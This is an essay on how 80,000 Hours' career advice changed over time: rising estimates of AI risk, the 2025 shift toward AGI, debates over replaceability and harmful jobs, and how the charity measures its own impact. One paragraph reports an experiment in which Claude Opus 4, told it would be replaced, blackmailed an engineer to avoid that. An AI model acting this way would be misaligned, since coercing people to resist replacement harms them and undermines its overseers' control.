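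Wiblin disclosed where his information came from: Bostrom, several people who worked on AI safety or policy, a major donor to the field and an unnamed computer science professor. Nearly everyone he named had already chosen to work on the problem or fund it. He also listed sceptics, such as the economist Robin Hanson, and conceded that the charity wasn't the best qualified to judge.

In August 2022 Benjamin Hilton replaced this with *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the longest profile the charity had written. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 10% within 100 years. Wiblin's 1–10% had covered the broader category of any "serious catastrophe", so the charity's estimate had risen by more than the difference between the two figures. Hilton was very uncertain. Some experts put the risk at 0.5% and others far above 50%, and he thought either could be right. He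 concluded that AI "may be" the world's most pressing problem.

Hilton estimated that around 300 people were working directly on AI risk, about two-thirds of them on technical research. A reader asked how the number could be so low after the problem had spent most of a decade at the top of effective altruism's agenda. Hilton answered that he was counting strictly, leaving out people who were still training as well as himself and his colleagues. His 90% confidence interval ran from about 100 people to 1,500. A later version of the profile raised the estimate to about 400, according to *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*.

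80,000 Hours has since replaced Hilton's article with one specifically about power-seeking AI. The organization described his case as mostly theoretical and said the new profile brought together recent experiments. Todd's chapter includes one of the best-known experiments of this kind, in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to fictional emails showing that a new model would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Todd reports that the model used the affair to blackmail the engineer in 90% of cases, and adds that people still debate whether self-preservation was the reason. 80,000 Hours called the evidence as a whole "far from definitive" but kept the problem at its highest priority.

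The newest version of the general argument, in Qureshi's *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026), depends less on machines misbehaving. It starts from the claim that economic growth has always depended on human labour, because only people could come up with new ideas and carry them out. If AI could do most of that work, companies could run as many copies as their hardware allowed and use them to design better AI. Some researchers think this could squeeze a century of progress into a decade. Institutions would then have little time to respond to several dangers at once, including losing control of AI and a small group using it to seize power. Qureshi adds that readers who doubt this may still have reason enough to worry about AI-designed weapons or deceptive systems.

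The successive estimates of the size of the field look like this:

| Date | People working on the problem | Yearly funding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2016 profile | A handful of researchers | A couple of million dollars |
| 2017 | Fewer than 100 | About $10 million |
| 2022 | About 300 | About $50 million (in 2020) |
| 2026 | A few thousand | Up to about $1 billion |

Some of the growth comes from wider definitions. Hilton counted only people trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, while Qureshi included everyone focused on the most important challenges from AI. Todd's $1 billion figure for alignment and control is a deliberate upper estimate.

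Most of the growth is probably real, though, and it weakens one of the original reasons for ranking AI first. On the charity's old scoring scale, an increase from $10 million to $1 billion would take four points off AI's score for neglectedness. Raising the estimated risk from about 3% to 10% would add back only one. AI has stayed on top partly because the charity came to think there was much less time left.

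### The 2025 shift

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It gave three reasons. AGI by 2030 now looked plausible, which most of the staff wouldn't have predicted five years earlier. People had a chance to influence how it went before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. And the charity was well placed to help more people take that chance.

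It promised to study the largest risks from AI in more depth, explain to more people how they could help, recruit more actively for jobs in the field and work faster. It also promised to keep its existing articles online for readers who cared about other problems, although it might promote them less. The job board would still list other kinds of work, but be more selective about it.

In return, the charity gave up nearly all research into careers unrelated to AI, and readers could assume it wouldn't publish new articles on other topics for the foreseeable future. It would also do less to build the effective altruism movement. About 12 of the 38 podcast episodes released in 2024 had focused on AI, and Rodriguez told a listener that she and her colleagues expected the share to be around 80% over the following two years. Advisers had less to change because they already prioritized people interested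 in AI.

Under the new focus, staff were to judge work by how much it would help AI go better, so work on pandemics or nuclear weapons could qualify. Some readers still objected, and one wanted the charity to launch the AI programme under a separate name. The charity had considered a separate website and didn't rule one out, but it wanted its main site to reflect how urgent the staff thought the problem was.

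80,000 Hours called the shift a bet that might not pay off. It acknowledged that other problems would become more neglected as a result, and referred people who wanted advice on those to organisations such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

80,000 Hours has since pushed back the forecast behind the decision. In early 2026, it changed "AGI by 2030" to "AGI within the next decade" in the version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on its own site. According to a note there, staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and they give neither period more than a 50% chance. The charity has kept its strategy, which is defensible because a large chance of AGI within ten years is still a good reason to focus on it, but the case for hurrying is now weaker.

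The shift also affected the ranking. 80,000 Hours warns that it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI, so its views on them rest mainly on past research and probably won't stay current. If global health or factory farming became much more promising, the staff would now be less likely to find out. They had described a similar danger in 2014, but with priorities research in place of AI.

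### The list after June 2025

The charity revised the list to match in June 2025, as 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains. The charity removed the problems that had tied for first in 2014, along with improving how institutions make decisions. 80,000 Hours calls these "meta" problems because solving them mainly helps people solve others, and it had always found them hard to rank against the rest. It still thought they were very important and kept its articles about them on its site. It also merged its separate categories into one ranking and folded nuclear weapons into great power conflict.

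AI gained several entries. Until then the main profile had mostly been about systems whose goals conflict with human interests. The charity added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. In these, a small group uses obedient AI systems to take control of a country or more. An earlier article on stable totalitarianism had covered a similar topic. The staff weren't sure how likely or severe such power grabs would be. They thought the problem might need recruits even more than AI takeover does, because so few people were working on it, but that it might also turn out less pressing once more people had looked into it.

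Growth has made the field less neglected, but dividing AI risk up like this partly offsets that, because by Todd's count only tens of people focus directly on the concentration of power.

In 2026 the order is:

1. Power-seeking AI systems
2. Extreme concentration of power through AI
3. Engineered pandemics
4. A group of emerging challenges, including the moral status of digital minds, a gradual loss of human control through competition, and the governance of space
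5. Great power conflict
6. Factory farming
7. The suffering of wild animals
8. Global health
9. Climate change

Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reprinted the list in January with the same entries at the top. Todd's book has the same top three, which he calls nearly tied. Global health, where the founders began, is second from last. The charity says that even the lowest entries are far more pressing than most problems people work on.

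### The book and the appeal

Todd's book came out on 26 May 2026, ten years after its first edition, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* describes it as fully rewritten for the current state of AI. Much of his case depends on the possibility that AI will take over AI research. He estimates that fewer than 10,000 people do frontier AI research today. If models could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of those engineers. He cites an estimate by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford group Forethought, that this would most likely produce three years of progress in one year, and possibly ten years of progress.

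Todd also estimates how far the search has come since 2009. On top of the hundredfold gain from choosing global health, he says that work on AI risk is plausibly "another 100 times more impactful again". The combined gain is 10,000-fold, at least ten times any figure in the charity's own range of 100 to 1,000 for its top problems. Both estimates are guesses, and Todd offers his tentatively, but the difference matters to a reader deciding whether to leave a good job in global health.

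Todd is still looking for pressing problems beyond AI safety. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Now that many prominent people share the worry, Todd asks which problem looks as strange today as AI safety did then, and suggests digital minds and gradual disempowerment. He also says that research into which problems to prioritize might itself be one of the most pressing problems, though the charity had taken it off the list a year earlier.

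The practical advice has become more urgent. Qureshi summarises an interview in which Todd explains how to move into AI risk work within months, and stresses that people without technical skills can do it too. 80,000 Hours' careers hub, *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, says "we urgently need lots of people". When the charity announced its shift in 2025, it still said that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI.

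On 30 November 2026 the podcast released *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, an appeal from its host, Rodriguez. She asks listeners who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and to have applied for several jobs by Christmas. She includes people already saving children's lives or sparing animals from torture. She says it is extremely painful to ask them to stop, then writes, "But I am asking." In its 2016 and 2022 profiles, the charity had set out a case and left readers to weigh it.

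Rodriguez makes the appeal because she thinks AI companies are close to handing AI development over to their own models, and that people could lose the ability to control or switch off those models within 12 to 18 months. That is much sooner than the charity's own forecast from the start of the year, in which AGI was more likely to arrive after 2030 than before. She cites experts who had recently shortened their forecasts, but says there might be more time. She addresses the appeal to people who already think superintelligence could be a year or two away.

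She tells those who switch that they can go back to their old causes if humanity gets through this. She also warns them that they may apply and hear nothing, and that the charity's advisers often see people give up once they learn how much work the move takes.

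## If you turn down a job, who takes it, and does that matter?

Anyone who answers Rodriguez's appeal and gets a job in AI safety will usually have beaten other applicants, and the employer would probably have hired one of them instead. The same is true in other careers that help people. Suppose a surgeon saves 100 lives. If she had chosen another profession, another surgeon would have saved most of the same patients, so her choice of career saved fewer than 100 lives, perhaps far fewer. This is the replaceability argument. 80,000 Hours used it in its early years, and in 2015 Todd apologised for how the charity had presented it.

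In *Replaceability* (2012), the blogger Jeff Kaufman considers a similar case, a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, or about 4,000 in total. A donor would have had to give GiveWell's top charity at the time $200,000 a year for forty years to do as much good. Kaufman then supposes she gets sick of the job and retires at 47. Her colleagues work longer hours while the hospital recruits, and other surgeons save the 2,000 or so people she would have operated on.

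But if the hospital hires its new surgeon from the next town, the hospital there must then replace that surgeon. Most of the later argument about replaceability concerns what happens further down this chain, and jobs that nobody else would have filled.

### The case for earning to give

MacAskill (2013) makes this argument in a philosophy journal article, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He imagines a graduate called Sophie who can work for a charity on $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 and give away $100,000. At the charity she would save ten lives a week, but the runner-up would have saved nine, so her working there saves only one more. If she takes the well-paid job, she displaces somebody who would have given away very little, so nearly all the good her donations do would not have happened otherwise.

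He combined this with two other advantages of money. Sophie's $100,000 would pay for two charity workers, and she could give it to a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one that had offered her a job. He assumed, more cautiously than in the example of the ten lives, that half the good done in the charity job would have happened without her. He multiplied 2 by 10 by 2 and guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating.

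Both factors of two assume that good charity workers are easy to find. If there are none, nobody will replace Sophie at the charity, and her donations can't hire anyone. The tenfold difference between charities would remain, but it is unrelated to replaceability.

### The excuse for harmful jobs

Many of the best-paid jobs were in industries that people suspected of doing harm. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, an early post by Sebastian Farquhar, supposes for the sake of argument that investment banking does harm. Many people want each banking job, so if one person turns it down, the bank will hire someone else. An altruist who takes the job is likely to care more about ethics than the person they displace, and to give away far more. Farquhar compares an altruist who donates half their income with the richest fifth of spenders, who donate about 0.4% of what they spend.

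Farquhar called the harm "somewhat less than it first appears" and told readers not to take such a job unless they could do a lot of good with it. He also promised further posts on what happens when everyone reasons this way, and on whether some work is wrong whatever its consequences. Readers who weren't sure they were replaceable could turn to 80,000 Hours' *The flat margin effect* (2012), which argues that a job that seems to greatly help or harm the economy will make a minimal difference to social welfare.

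MacAskill went further than Farquhar, arguing that it is often ethically better to earn to give in a "morally controversial" career, such as petrochemical engineering, than in a harmless one that pays less. He excluded careers he called reprehensible, such as killing for hire and guarding a concentration camp.

### What Todd took back

In July 2015 Todd published 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still thought the surgeon argument was good, but it shows only that people do less good in a job than they seem to, not how much less. Readers had been treating "less" as "almost none". Some had reasoned that the harm they would do in a dubious job didn't matter because somebody else would do it, and others that there was no point in joining an excellent charity. Todd replied that if people's true impact is 50% of what it seems, half of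 a large harm or benefit is still large.

He also had reasons to think the true figure could be high. An employer that loses its preferred candidate often can't find a suitable substitute at the same salary and leaves the post empty, in which case the candidate wasn't replaceable. If the employer does hire its second choice, that person may be much worse, since organisations often told the charity that they struggled to hire. A runner-up who isn't hired can also do something useful elsewhere, which starts a chain of further effects that are hard to trace.

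Todd still distinguished between what people do directly and the difference they make, which he thought most advice on ethical careers ignored. He also still accepted the replaceability argument for earning to give, because so few people donate 30% or more of their income that nobody would have given the money in the donor's place. The same applies to a journalist who covers neglected subjects, since a typical replacement would have written about something else. But he now called replaceability a relatively weak reason to earn to give. He thought it mattered more that some people are unusually good at making money, that donors can switch causes, that there is good research on where to give, and that highly paid jobs often build career capital.

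Todd withdrew the simple version of the argument. The 2015 article acknowledges that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that people could just compare themselves with whoever would have got the job, and that their direct impact was typically near zero. The charity had used this as a partial defence of jobs that might do harm. Todd had earlier written, in a comment on another critic's blog, that 80,000 Hours had never told anyone their net direct impact in a harmful career was zero.

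Todd had known about the complications for years. His master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), criticised a "Simple Analysis" that compares a person with their immediate replacement, and proposed a "Sophisticated Analysis" that follows the whole chain of replacements. In the retraction, he explained that most people ignored counterfactuals altogether, but the charity found a full account hard to give, and the short version misled people. He thought it might have been better not to draw attention to the idea at all.

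The charity had been slow to correct the misuse even after noticing it, partly because Todd wanted to write a better analysis first and never found the time. He worried that some people had been put off jobs at high-impact organisations, "ironically, including at 80,000 Hours", and apologised on behalf of himself and his colleagues. Nobody knows how many people this affected. One graduate who had planned to save lives by researching infectious diseases later described first reading about replaceability as "a gut punch". They concluded that competing for research posts would be futile and became depressed for a time.

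Todd's new advice was either to research the job, for example by asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you, or to focus on questions that are easier to answer: whether the organisation does important work, whether you would gain career capital, and whether the job suits you. Someone who suits a job unusually well is probably hard to replace anyway.

### A worked example

Suppose a charity offers you a job in which you would do 100 units of good, and the runner-up would do 80. On the simple comparison, you add 20 units by taking the job.

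If you accept, though, the runner-up goes elsewhere and produces 60 in a job where somebody else would have produced 50. That adds another 10, so you now add 30. There is also a 30% chance that the charity would have left the post empty without you, and in that case you add the full 100. On average you add

0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 100 = 51

You also have to give something up to take the job. If you would have added 25 in your next-best job, the gain from accepting is 51 − 25 = 26. (The 25 has to be a counterfactual figure as well. If it only measures what you would seem to do there, it is too high, because somebody else may fill that post.)

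The gain depends heavily on the chance that the post would stay empty. It ranges from 5, if the charity would certainly have hired the runner-up, to 75, if it would certainly have hired nobody. The runner-up's ability matters less, since the gain would still be 12 even if the runner-up were exactly as good as you. Asking an employer what it would do without you is therefore likely to be more useful than guessing how good the other applicants are.

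The example also stops the chain early, ignoring what happens to the person who would have produced 50. If they find a post that would otherwise have stayed empty and produce 40 there, the gain more than doubles, from 26 to 54. But the people along the chain may not share your priorities. If the runner-up moves to a cause you consider a tenth as important, the 10 units from that step shrink to 1, and the gain falls from 26 to just under 20. People further down the chain are less and less likely to share your priorities, so it is safer to rely on the good you do yourself than on the good done by those you displace.

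### How much better is the best applicant?

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) tested the common assumption that the top candidate for a popular job is replaceable because, among hundreds of applicants, the second-best should be nearly as good. It used a spreadsheet that generated applicants at random, and the result depended on how ability was distributed among them.

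If ability is normally distributed, like height, the common assumption is right. The gap between the top two applicants narrows as more people apply and settles at around 0.3 standard deviations. But some kinds of performance are distributed more like income or academic citations, where most people have little and a few have an enormous amount. When ability was modelled with a log-normal distribution, which has this shape, the gap between the top two grew as the pool got larger. More applicants meant more people who might rival the best one, but also a better chance that the best one was far ahead of everyone else. With the values in the model, the second effect was stronger. At a lower spread, the two effects cancelled out and the gap stayed the same.

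Someone who barely gets into a large intake is much more replaceable than someone who wins a single post, even if both employers receive the same number of applications. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. One organisation that had told the charity it had many similarly good candidates turned out to be hiring ten people.

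The charity was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. It had seen evidence that output is normally distributed even in some complex jobs, such as medicine, and suspected a wider spread in research. Applicants are also more alike than the general population, since people who would be terrible at the job don't apply and the most brilliant look for more senior roles. Employers misjudge applicants too, and the gaps shrank when the charity added these errors to the model.

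There is little direct evidence. When leaders in effective altruism estimated the dollar difference in value between their first and second choices for a job, the median was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff, but apparently only seven people answered. They were also comparing someone they knew with someone they had turned down. If interviewing the same applicants again might have led to a different choice, the person hired can't be very hard to replace.

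### What economists would say

MacAskill and Todd asked an economist, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, how many more jobs of a given type appear, on average, when one more person starts looking for that type of work. His answer for ordinary labour markets, published in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, is between zero and one.

Each newcomer pushes wages down by a minuscule amount. Employers respond by hiring slightly more people, and some workers respond by leaving for other industries. The newcomer's job is therefore partly an extra job and partly one that somebody else has left. The split depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to pay. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when wages fall by 1%. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage of workers who leave when that happens. The number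 of extra jobs is

e_d / (e_s + e_d)

If the two elasticities are equal, one newcomer creates half a job on average. If workers are twice as responsive to wages as employers are, the average is a third of a job. If a thousand newcomers would create 500 jobs between them, most change nothing and a few tip some employer into hiring, so each newcomer's expected effect is half a job.

| Type of work | Extra jobs per newcomer | Reason |
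|---|---|---|
| Medical school places, trainee barristers in Britain | About 0 | The number of places is fixed |
| Banking and consultancy | Less than 0.5 | Workers can easily move to other industries |
| Qualified doctors in Britain | About 0.5 to 0.6 | Hospitals have few substitutes for doctors, and doctors rarely want other work |
| Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | People who want this work tend to stay when pay falls |
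| Very specialised employers, such as GiveWell | Close to 1 | They can't find enough suitable people |

These figures are informed guesses, because economists have hardly any estimates for particular industries. One study of how nurses respond to pay at individual hospitals found elasticities of 1.3 to 3.8, and another found 0.1. If similar elasticities held for a whole profession, and the elasticity of demand were 1, a newcomer might create between 0.2 and 0.9 of a job. The model also treats all workers as equally skilled and counts jobs without measuring the good or harm people do in them.

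Even so, the table fits badly with the early case for earning to give. MacAskill had assumed that charity jobs are highly replaceable because so many people want them. In this model, that enthusiasm makes them less replaceable, because rejected applicants don't leave for other industries, and their willingness to work for modest pay lets charities hire more of them. Bankers are more replaceable than charity workers in the model, which partly supports the excuse for taking a harmful job, but taking one still does some harm.

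The table's figure for very specialised employers draws on an earlier argument by Ben Kuhn. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, he pointed out that some firms don't have a fixed number of posts. The trading firm Jane Street, popular with people who earn to give, hired everyone who met its standard. Somebody who joined such a firm took nobody's place, so the firm gained a full extra employee. Kuhn didn't think Jane Street did anything unethical, but he wanted people to stop using replaceability as an all-purpose answer to the charge that their work did harm. One of his readers added that if firms are struggling to find good people, the best charities probably are too.

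Paul Christiano, who later became a leading researcher in AI alignment, disagreed with part of this in the comments. Firms have to set their hiring standards somehow, and he expected those standards to rise as more people enter the industry, which would offset some of the newcomer's effect. A firm that seems to hire everyone good enough may therefore be responding to supply and demand without noticing. He agreed with Kuhn that many, and perhaps most, uses of replaceability in the movement made people's reasoning worse. In the same discussion, Todd estimated that each newcomer usually adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs, which he considered too many to ignore.

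### Christiano's answer

Christiano (2013) discussed this problem in draft notes on whether to work on a project or pay for others to do it. The natural approach is to estimate how much the project gains from another worker and from another dollar, adjust both for what would have happened anyway, and compare them given what you could earn. That seems to require knowing how replaceable you are. He had already gone through a series of ways to answer that in January of the same year, each meant to be less naive than the last.

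He began with the view that only the direct results of a job count, then moved to the reply that somebody else will do it anyway, so only the salary matters. He then considered elasticities. Since workers can usually move between industries, he thought one newcomer would have little effect on how much of a given kind of work gets done, which again seems to imply that only the salary matters.

But displaced workers keep working. If you take job X, the person who would have had it takes job Y, displacing someone else, and so on, until the total workforce is larger by one person doing whatever the market pays for at the margin. On this view, it hardly matters which job you take. A nurse and a banker with the same abilities would both add one worker's labor, spread over many industries.

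That conclusion also assumes that people choose jobs only for the pay. If everyone did, the jobs that got done would be the ones that produced the most economic value, whereas if everyone chose only by how much good they could do, the work that helped people most would get done. The real world is somewhere in between, and a person who accepts lower pay to do useful work moves it slightly towards the world where everyone chooses by how much good they can do. So Christiano suggested that altruists affect the world mainly by changing what the workforce as a whole is willing to work for, much as donors change what people are willing to pay for.

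Christiano wasn't sure that his later steps were reasonable, and asked for help from people who knew more economics. His reasoning also doesn't hold for someone whose values are so unusual that they take jobs nobody else would consider. This exception may well have applied to early AI safety research, when there were so few researchers that there was hardly anyone to displace.

### Four views, simulated

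Another member of the movement later used simulations to compare four ways of estimating a person's impact. The "naive view" counts everything you do in the job. The "single comparison view" subtracts what your immediate replacement would have done. The "replacement view", named after the baseball statistic Wins Above Replacement, subtracts what the least able person who can get into the field would have done. The "God view" compares the total good done in the world if you take the job with the total if you don't. The author treated the God view as the right answer, although nobody could calculate it in real life.

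A small example shows why the replacement view might work. Three people in equally important posts produce 100, 90 and 80, and a fourth, who can't get a post, would produce 70. If the best of them had never joined, the other two would each have moved up one place and the fourth would have taken the last post, for a total of 240 instead of 270. The best person therefore adds 30, their 100 minus the outsider's 70. The single comparison view gives only 10, the gap between the best and second-best person, because it leaves out the later steps in the chain.

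In the simulations, people had different levels of talent and jobs had different multipliers, so that a talented person achieved more in some posts than in others. Both varied log-normally. The most talented people got the best jobs, and those without jobs produced nothing. The author then picked somebody at random from the people with jobs in each of two fields, treated this pair as one person with a choice to make, and recorded which field each view favoured. After 10,000 runs of each scenario, the views had chosen field A this often:

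| Scenario | Naive | Single comparison | Replacement | God |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical fields, each with 1,000 people and 100 jobs | 49.9% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| People in A are more talented | 69.6% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| B has only 100 people and 10 jobs | 50.7% | 26.0% | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| B has 200 people for 100 jobs, so A is more competitive | 67.9% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 56.5% |

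The naive view overrated talented and competitive fields. The single comparison view did badly in the third scenario, where it favoured the small field about three times in four although neither field was better on average. The gap between one person and the next tends to be bigger in a small field, so everyone looks harder to replace. 80,000 Hours sometimes presented the single comparison view in its early days, and it could have misled anyone comparing a tiny field with a large one. The replacement view stayed within four percentage points of the God view every time.

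This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the percentages show only how often each view chose field A. Two views can choose it equally often while disagreeing about which runs to choose it in. Tossing a coin would have produced almost the same percentages as the God view in the first and third scenarios. The model also assumes that employers always recognise the best candidate and that everyone below moves up at once, whereas real posts can stay empty for months. It is also unclear whom to use as the replacement-level person. For a researcher on wild animal welfare, it could be the weakest researcher in that speciality or in animal welfare generally. The author put only a 15% probability on the claim that people would do noticeably more good if they adopted the replacement view.

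### Does it excuse harm?

The chain so far has mostly passed on good deeds. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, his 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his children are small, and the family is under strain because his wife has to work. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The older man replies that the research will go ahead anyway, and if George refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue it with much more zeal.

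A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, seems bound to tell George to take the job. Pomona College's course notes, *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), describe two faults that Williams thought this showed in utilitarianism. First, it makes George responsible for what the other man would do, as though failing to prevent something were the same as doing it. Second, it leaves him no room for integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and the utilitarian asks him to set it aside because somebody else is enthusiastic about them. By the same utilitarian reasoning, George's duty to take the job would be stronger if the next candidate were more ruthless.

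The reasoning also extends beyond chemists. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* points out that almost anyone who tortured prisoners or worked in a death camp could truthfully have said that someone else would have done it, and we don't think this makes their actions permissible. Todd used a similar example in his retraction. If a hitman is about to shoot somebody, it is still wrong for you to shoot the victim first, because you would be the one who killed them, even though they would have died anyway.

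Consequentialists reply by asking what the people who stand to be harmed would want. MacAskill does this for Sophie, now considering a job at an oil company. The company's emissions harm everyone slightly, but if she causes no more of them than her replacement would have, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people helped by her donations are much better off. He argues that all of the world's poorest people would want her to take it if they understood the situation. The same reasoning applies to George. People who might die from the weapons would surely want the reluctant chemist in the laboratory instead of the keen one, because his refusal would spare him from taking part but leave them at greater risk.

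MacAskill adds two historical cases. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx's research. Few people think that Schindler should have kept out of the arms trade or that Engels lacked integrity. Even Williams accepted that comparing outcomes can sometimes decide what someone should do. In his other example, a traveller, Jim, can save 19 captives by shooting one who would have died anyway. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but he objected that utilitarians find the decision too easy.

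MacAskill grants, for the sake of argument, that George has a strong reason to refuse, but replies that most graduates aren't like George, because they have no deep commitment against banking or oil. Some who think they have one may be mistaken about what it requires. For example, a climate campaigner who refuses to work for an oil company may be giving up her best chance to fund work against climate change.

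This reply is strong when the facts are as clear as they are in Williams's story, but in the real job market they seldom are. Suppose George would do 40 units of harm in the job and the keen man 100, and there is a 30% chance that the laboratory would otherwise have hired nobody. If George takes the job, there is a 70% chance that he prevents 60 units of harm and a 30% chance that he causes 40, so on average he prevents 30. But anyone who counts the useful work that displaced charity workers do elsewhere must also count what the keen man does in his next-best job. If he goes to another weapons laboratory and does 50 units of extra harm there, George has a 70% chance of preventing only 10 units and still a 30% chance of causing 40, so on average he causes 5.

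"It makes no difference if I do it" can be false in other ways. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the phrase in the 1970s, and Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) illustrates it with a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. Further notes from Pomona College (2021) explain that some effects spiral. When a party loses a few supporters, others see less point in voting for it, so one lost vote can matter more than it seems to. A weapons laboratory that chemists keep turning down might likewise lose more applicants. Glover also discussed the idea that not doing your part can be unfair even when your part changes nothing.

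Some jobs may do too much harm for donations to make up for. A reply to MacAskill on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog quoted a man named Allen, who said he had spent more than three decades on Wall Street. When asked how much everyone who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give to charity to undo the damage, Allen replied, "More than they have ever made." His answer is about one of the worst parts of finance and doesn't tell us much about the rest.

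80,000 Hours now advises against nearly all careers that directly cause serious harm, even when the benefits seem larger and even if somebody else would take the job. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, an 80,000 Hours article MacAskill co-wrote, argues that such work can damage your reputation and character, and that people who expect great benefits from doing harm have usually overestimated them. It also considers the signal the job sends to others, which Farquhar had dismissed on the grounds that your choice wouldn't influence anyone much. The article adds that there are often similar but harmless jobs that are almost as good.

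The advice also allows for the possibility that consequentialism is false. In a survey of 931 philosophers, only 24% accepted or leaned towards it. If there is a fair chance that causing harm is wrong whatever the results, it makes sense to avoid doing harm when you have other good options. The charity's tentative list of jobs to avoid includes weapons development, which would rule out George's job, though it treats work at frontier AI companies as a separate question.

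It makes an exception for cases like Schindler's, where the benefits are overwhelming. As a rough guide, it suggests the benefits should be 100 times the harm, though it says people's thresholds might range from 10 to 1,000 times depending on their moral views. Two to five times might be enough if the harm is a side effect or the people affected have consented to the risk.

The charity applies this to someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. It estimates that the donations do as much good as giving $4 million to random Americans, while an average finance worker does perhaps $40,000 to $70,000 of harm a year. The benefit is more than 50 times the harm, and replaceability plays almost no part in the calculation. Since 50 is less than 100, the charity also considers how the harm comes about. It objects morally to those who sold people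 mortgages they probably couldn't afford and hid the danger from them, but not to a hedge fund trader who profits at the expense of other investors, who know the risks.

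## Did people go where the rankings pointed?

In the early 2010s, many of the people 80,000 Hours influenced took the well-paid jobs it recommended. In *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), the charity counted 107 people who had significantly changed their career plans, 39 of whom were earning to give. They expected to donate over £2.5 million in the next three years and credited the charity with £700,000 of that.

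When the advice later changed, people's destinations changed too. 80,000 Hours now counts more than 1,000 people who moved towards work on AI risk with the help of its "support, resources, and research", a phrase that could cover months of advice or a single article. People seem to have gone where the charity pointed, but the same pattern would have appeared if people who already wanted to work on AI had sought out advisers who agreed with them.

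### What 80,000 Hours counts

Use of the charity's services grew quickly in the early 2020s, according to the review of 2023 to mid-2025 that 80,000 Hours published:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for advice | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Advice calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Clicks on job-board vacancies | 146,532 | 221,906 | 431,602 | 781,381 | 961,519 |

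Calls levelled off because the charity was short of advisers and became choosier about applicants. People who had a call in 2024 gave it an average of 6 out of 7 for usefulness, though someone can find a call useful without changing what they do.

The charity knew of 142 people who found an opportunity on its job board and took it up in 2024, or one for every 6,800 clicks. These opportunities can be grants or volunteer projects as well as jobs. The charity thinks the true number of people could be up to three times higher, because it hears about some placements late or not at all.

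More recently, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 further placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, job-board applicants made up about 21% of the top candidates. Employers who have hired through the board are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. Some of those candidates would have found the vacancy on the employer's own website anyway.

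The headhunting service provides better evidence of cause and effect. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it ran 491 searches on behalf of hiring managers, and the charity knew of 24 placements in which a search had made some difference. In 15 cases, the employer hired someone who hadn't applied by another route and whom it wasn't otherwise considering. This is good evidence that the search changed who got the job, but the person hired might otherwise have taken a different job in AI safety.

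Most of these totals include people who went to work on other problems, so they can't show how many chose AI. Even a breakdown by problem would need careful interpretation, because advisers already favoured applicants who were interested in AI. The charity also says that keeping the review short made it more positive than it would otherwise have been.

### How the charity decides what it caused

For years, 80,000 Hours mainly tracked "significant plan changes". Its *New definition of a significant plan change* counted one whenever someone told the charity that it had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would increase their impact. The count therefore relied on people's own judgment of the cause and the benefit, and could include changes they hadn't yet made. A separate evaluation every year or two covered harder questions, such as whether another group would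 have caused the change anyway.

80,000 Hours adopted a stricter test in 2019. The person must have started a different job or degree, with at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without the charity. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them passed this test. If all 266 were exactly at the threshold, the charity would have caused about 80 of the changes. Staff picked out 19 cases as the most impressive. People most often credited the website, where the charity publishes its problem ranking, rather than the advice calls.

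80,000 Hours studies its biggest apparent successes more closely. It interviews the person and others who can judge their work, then roughly estimates how much good they have done. Around the end of each year, it also checks how earlier changes turned out, and it has followed some people for years. The staff member who used to run these evaluations said they took hundreds of hours, and that staff often disagreed with each other, and with their own earlier ratings, about how much a change was worth. People might also flatter an interviewer from the charity that helped them, so one year outsiders did the interviews.

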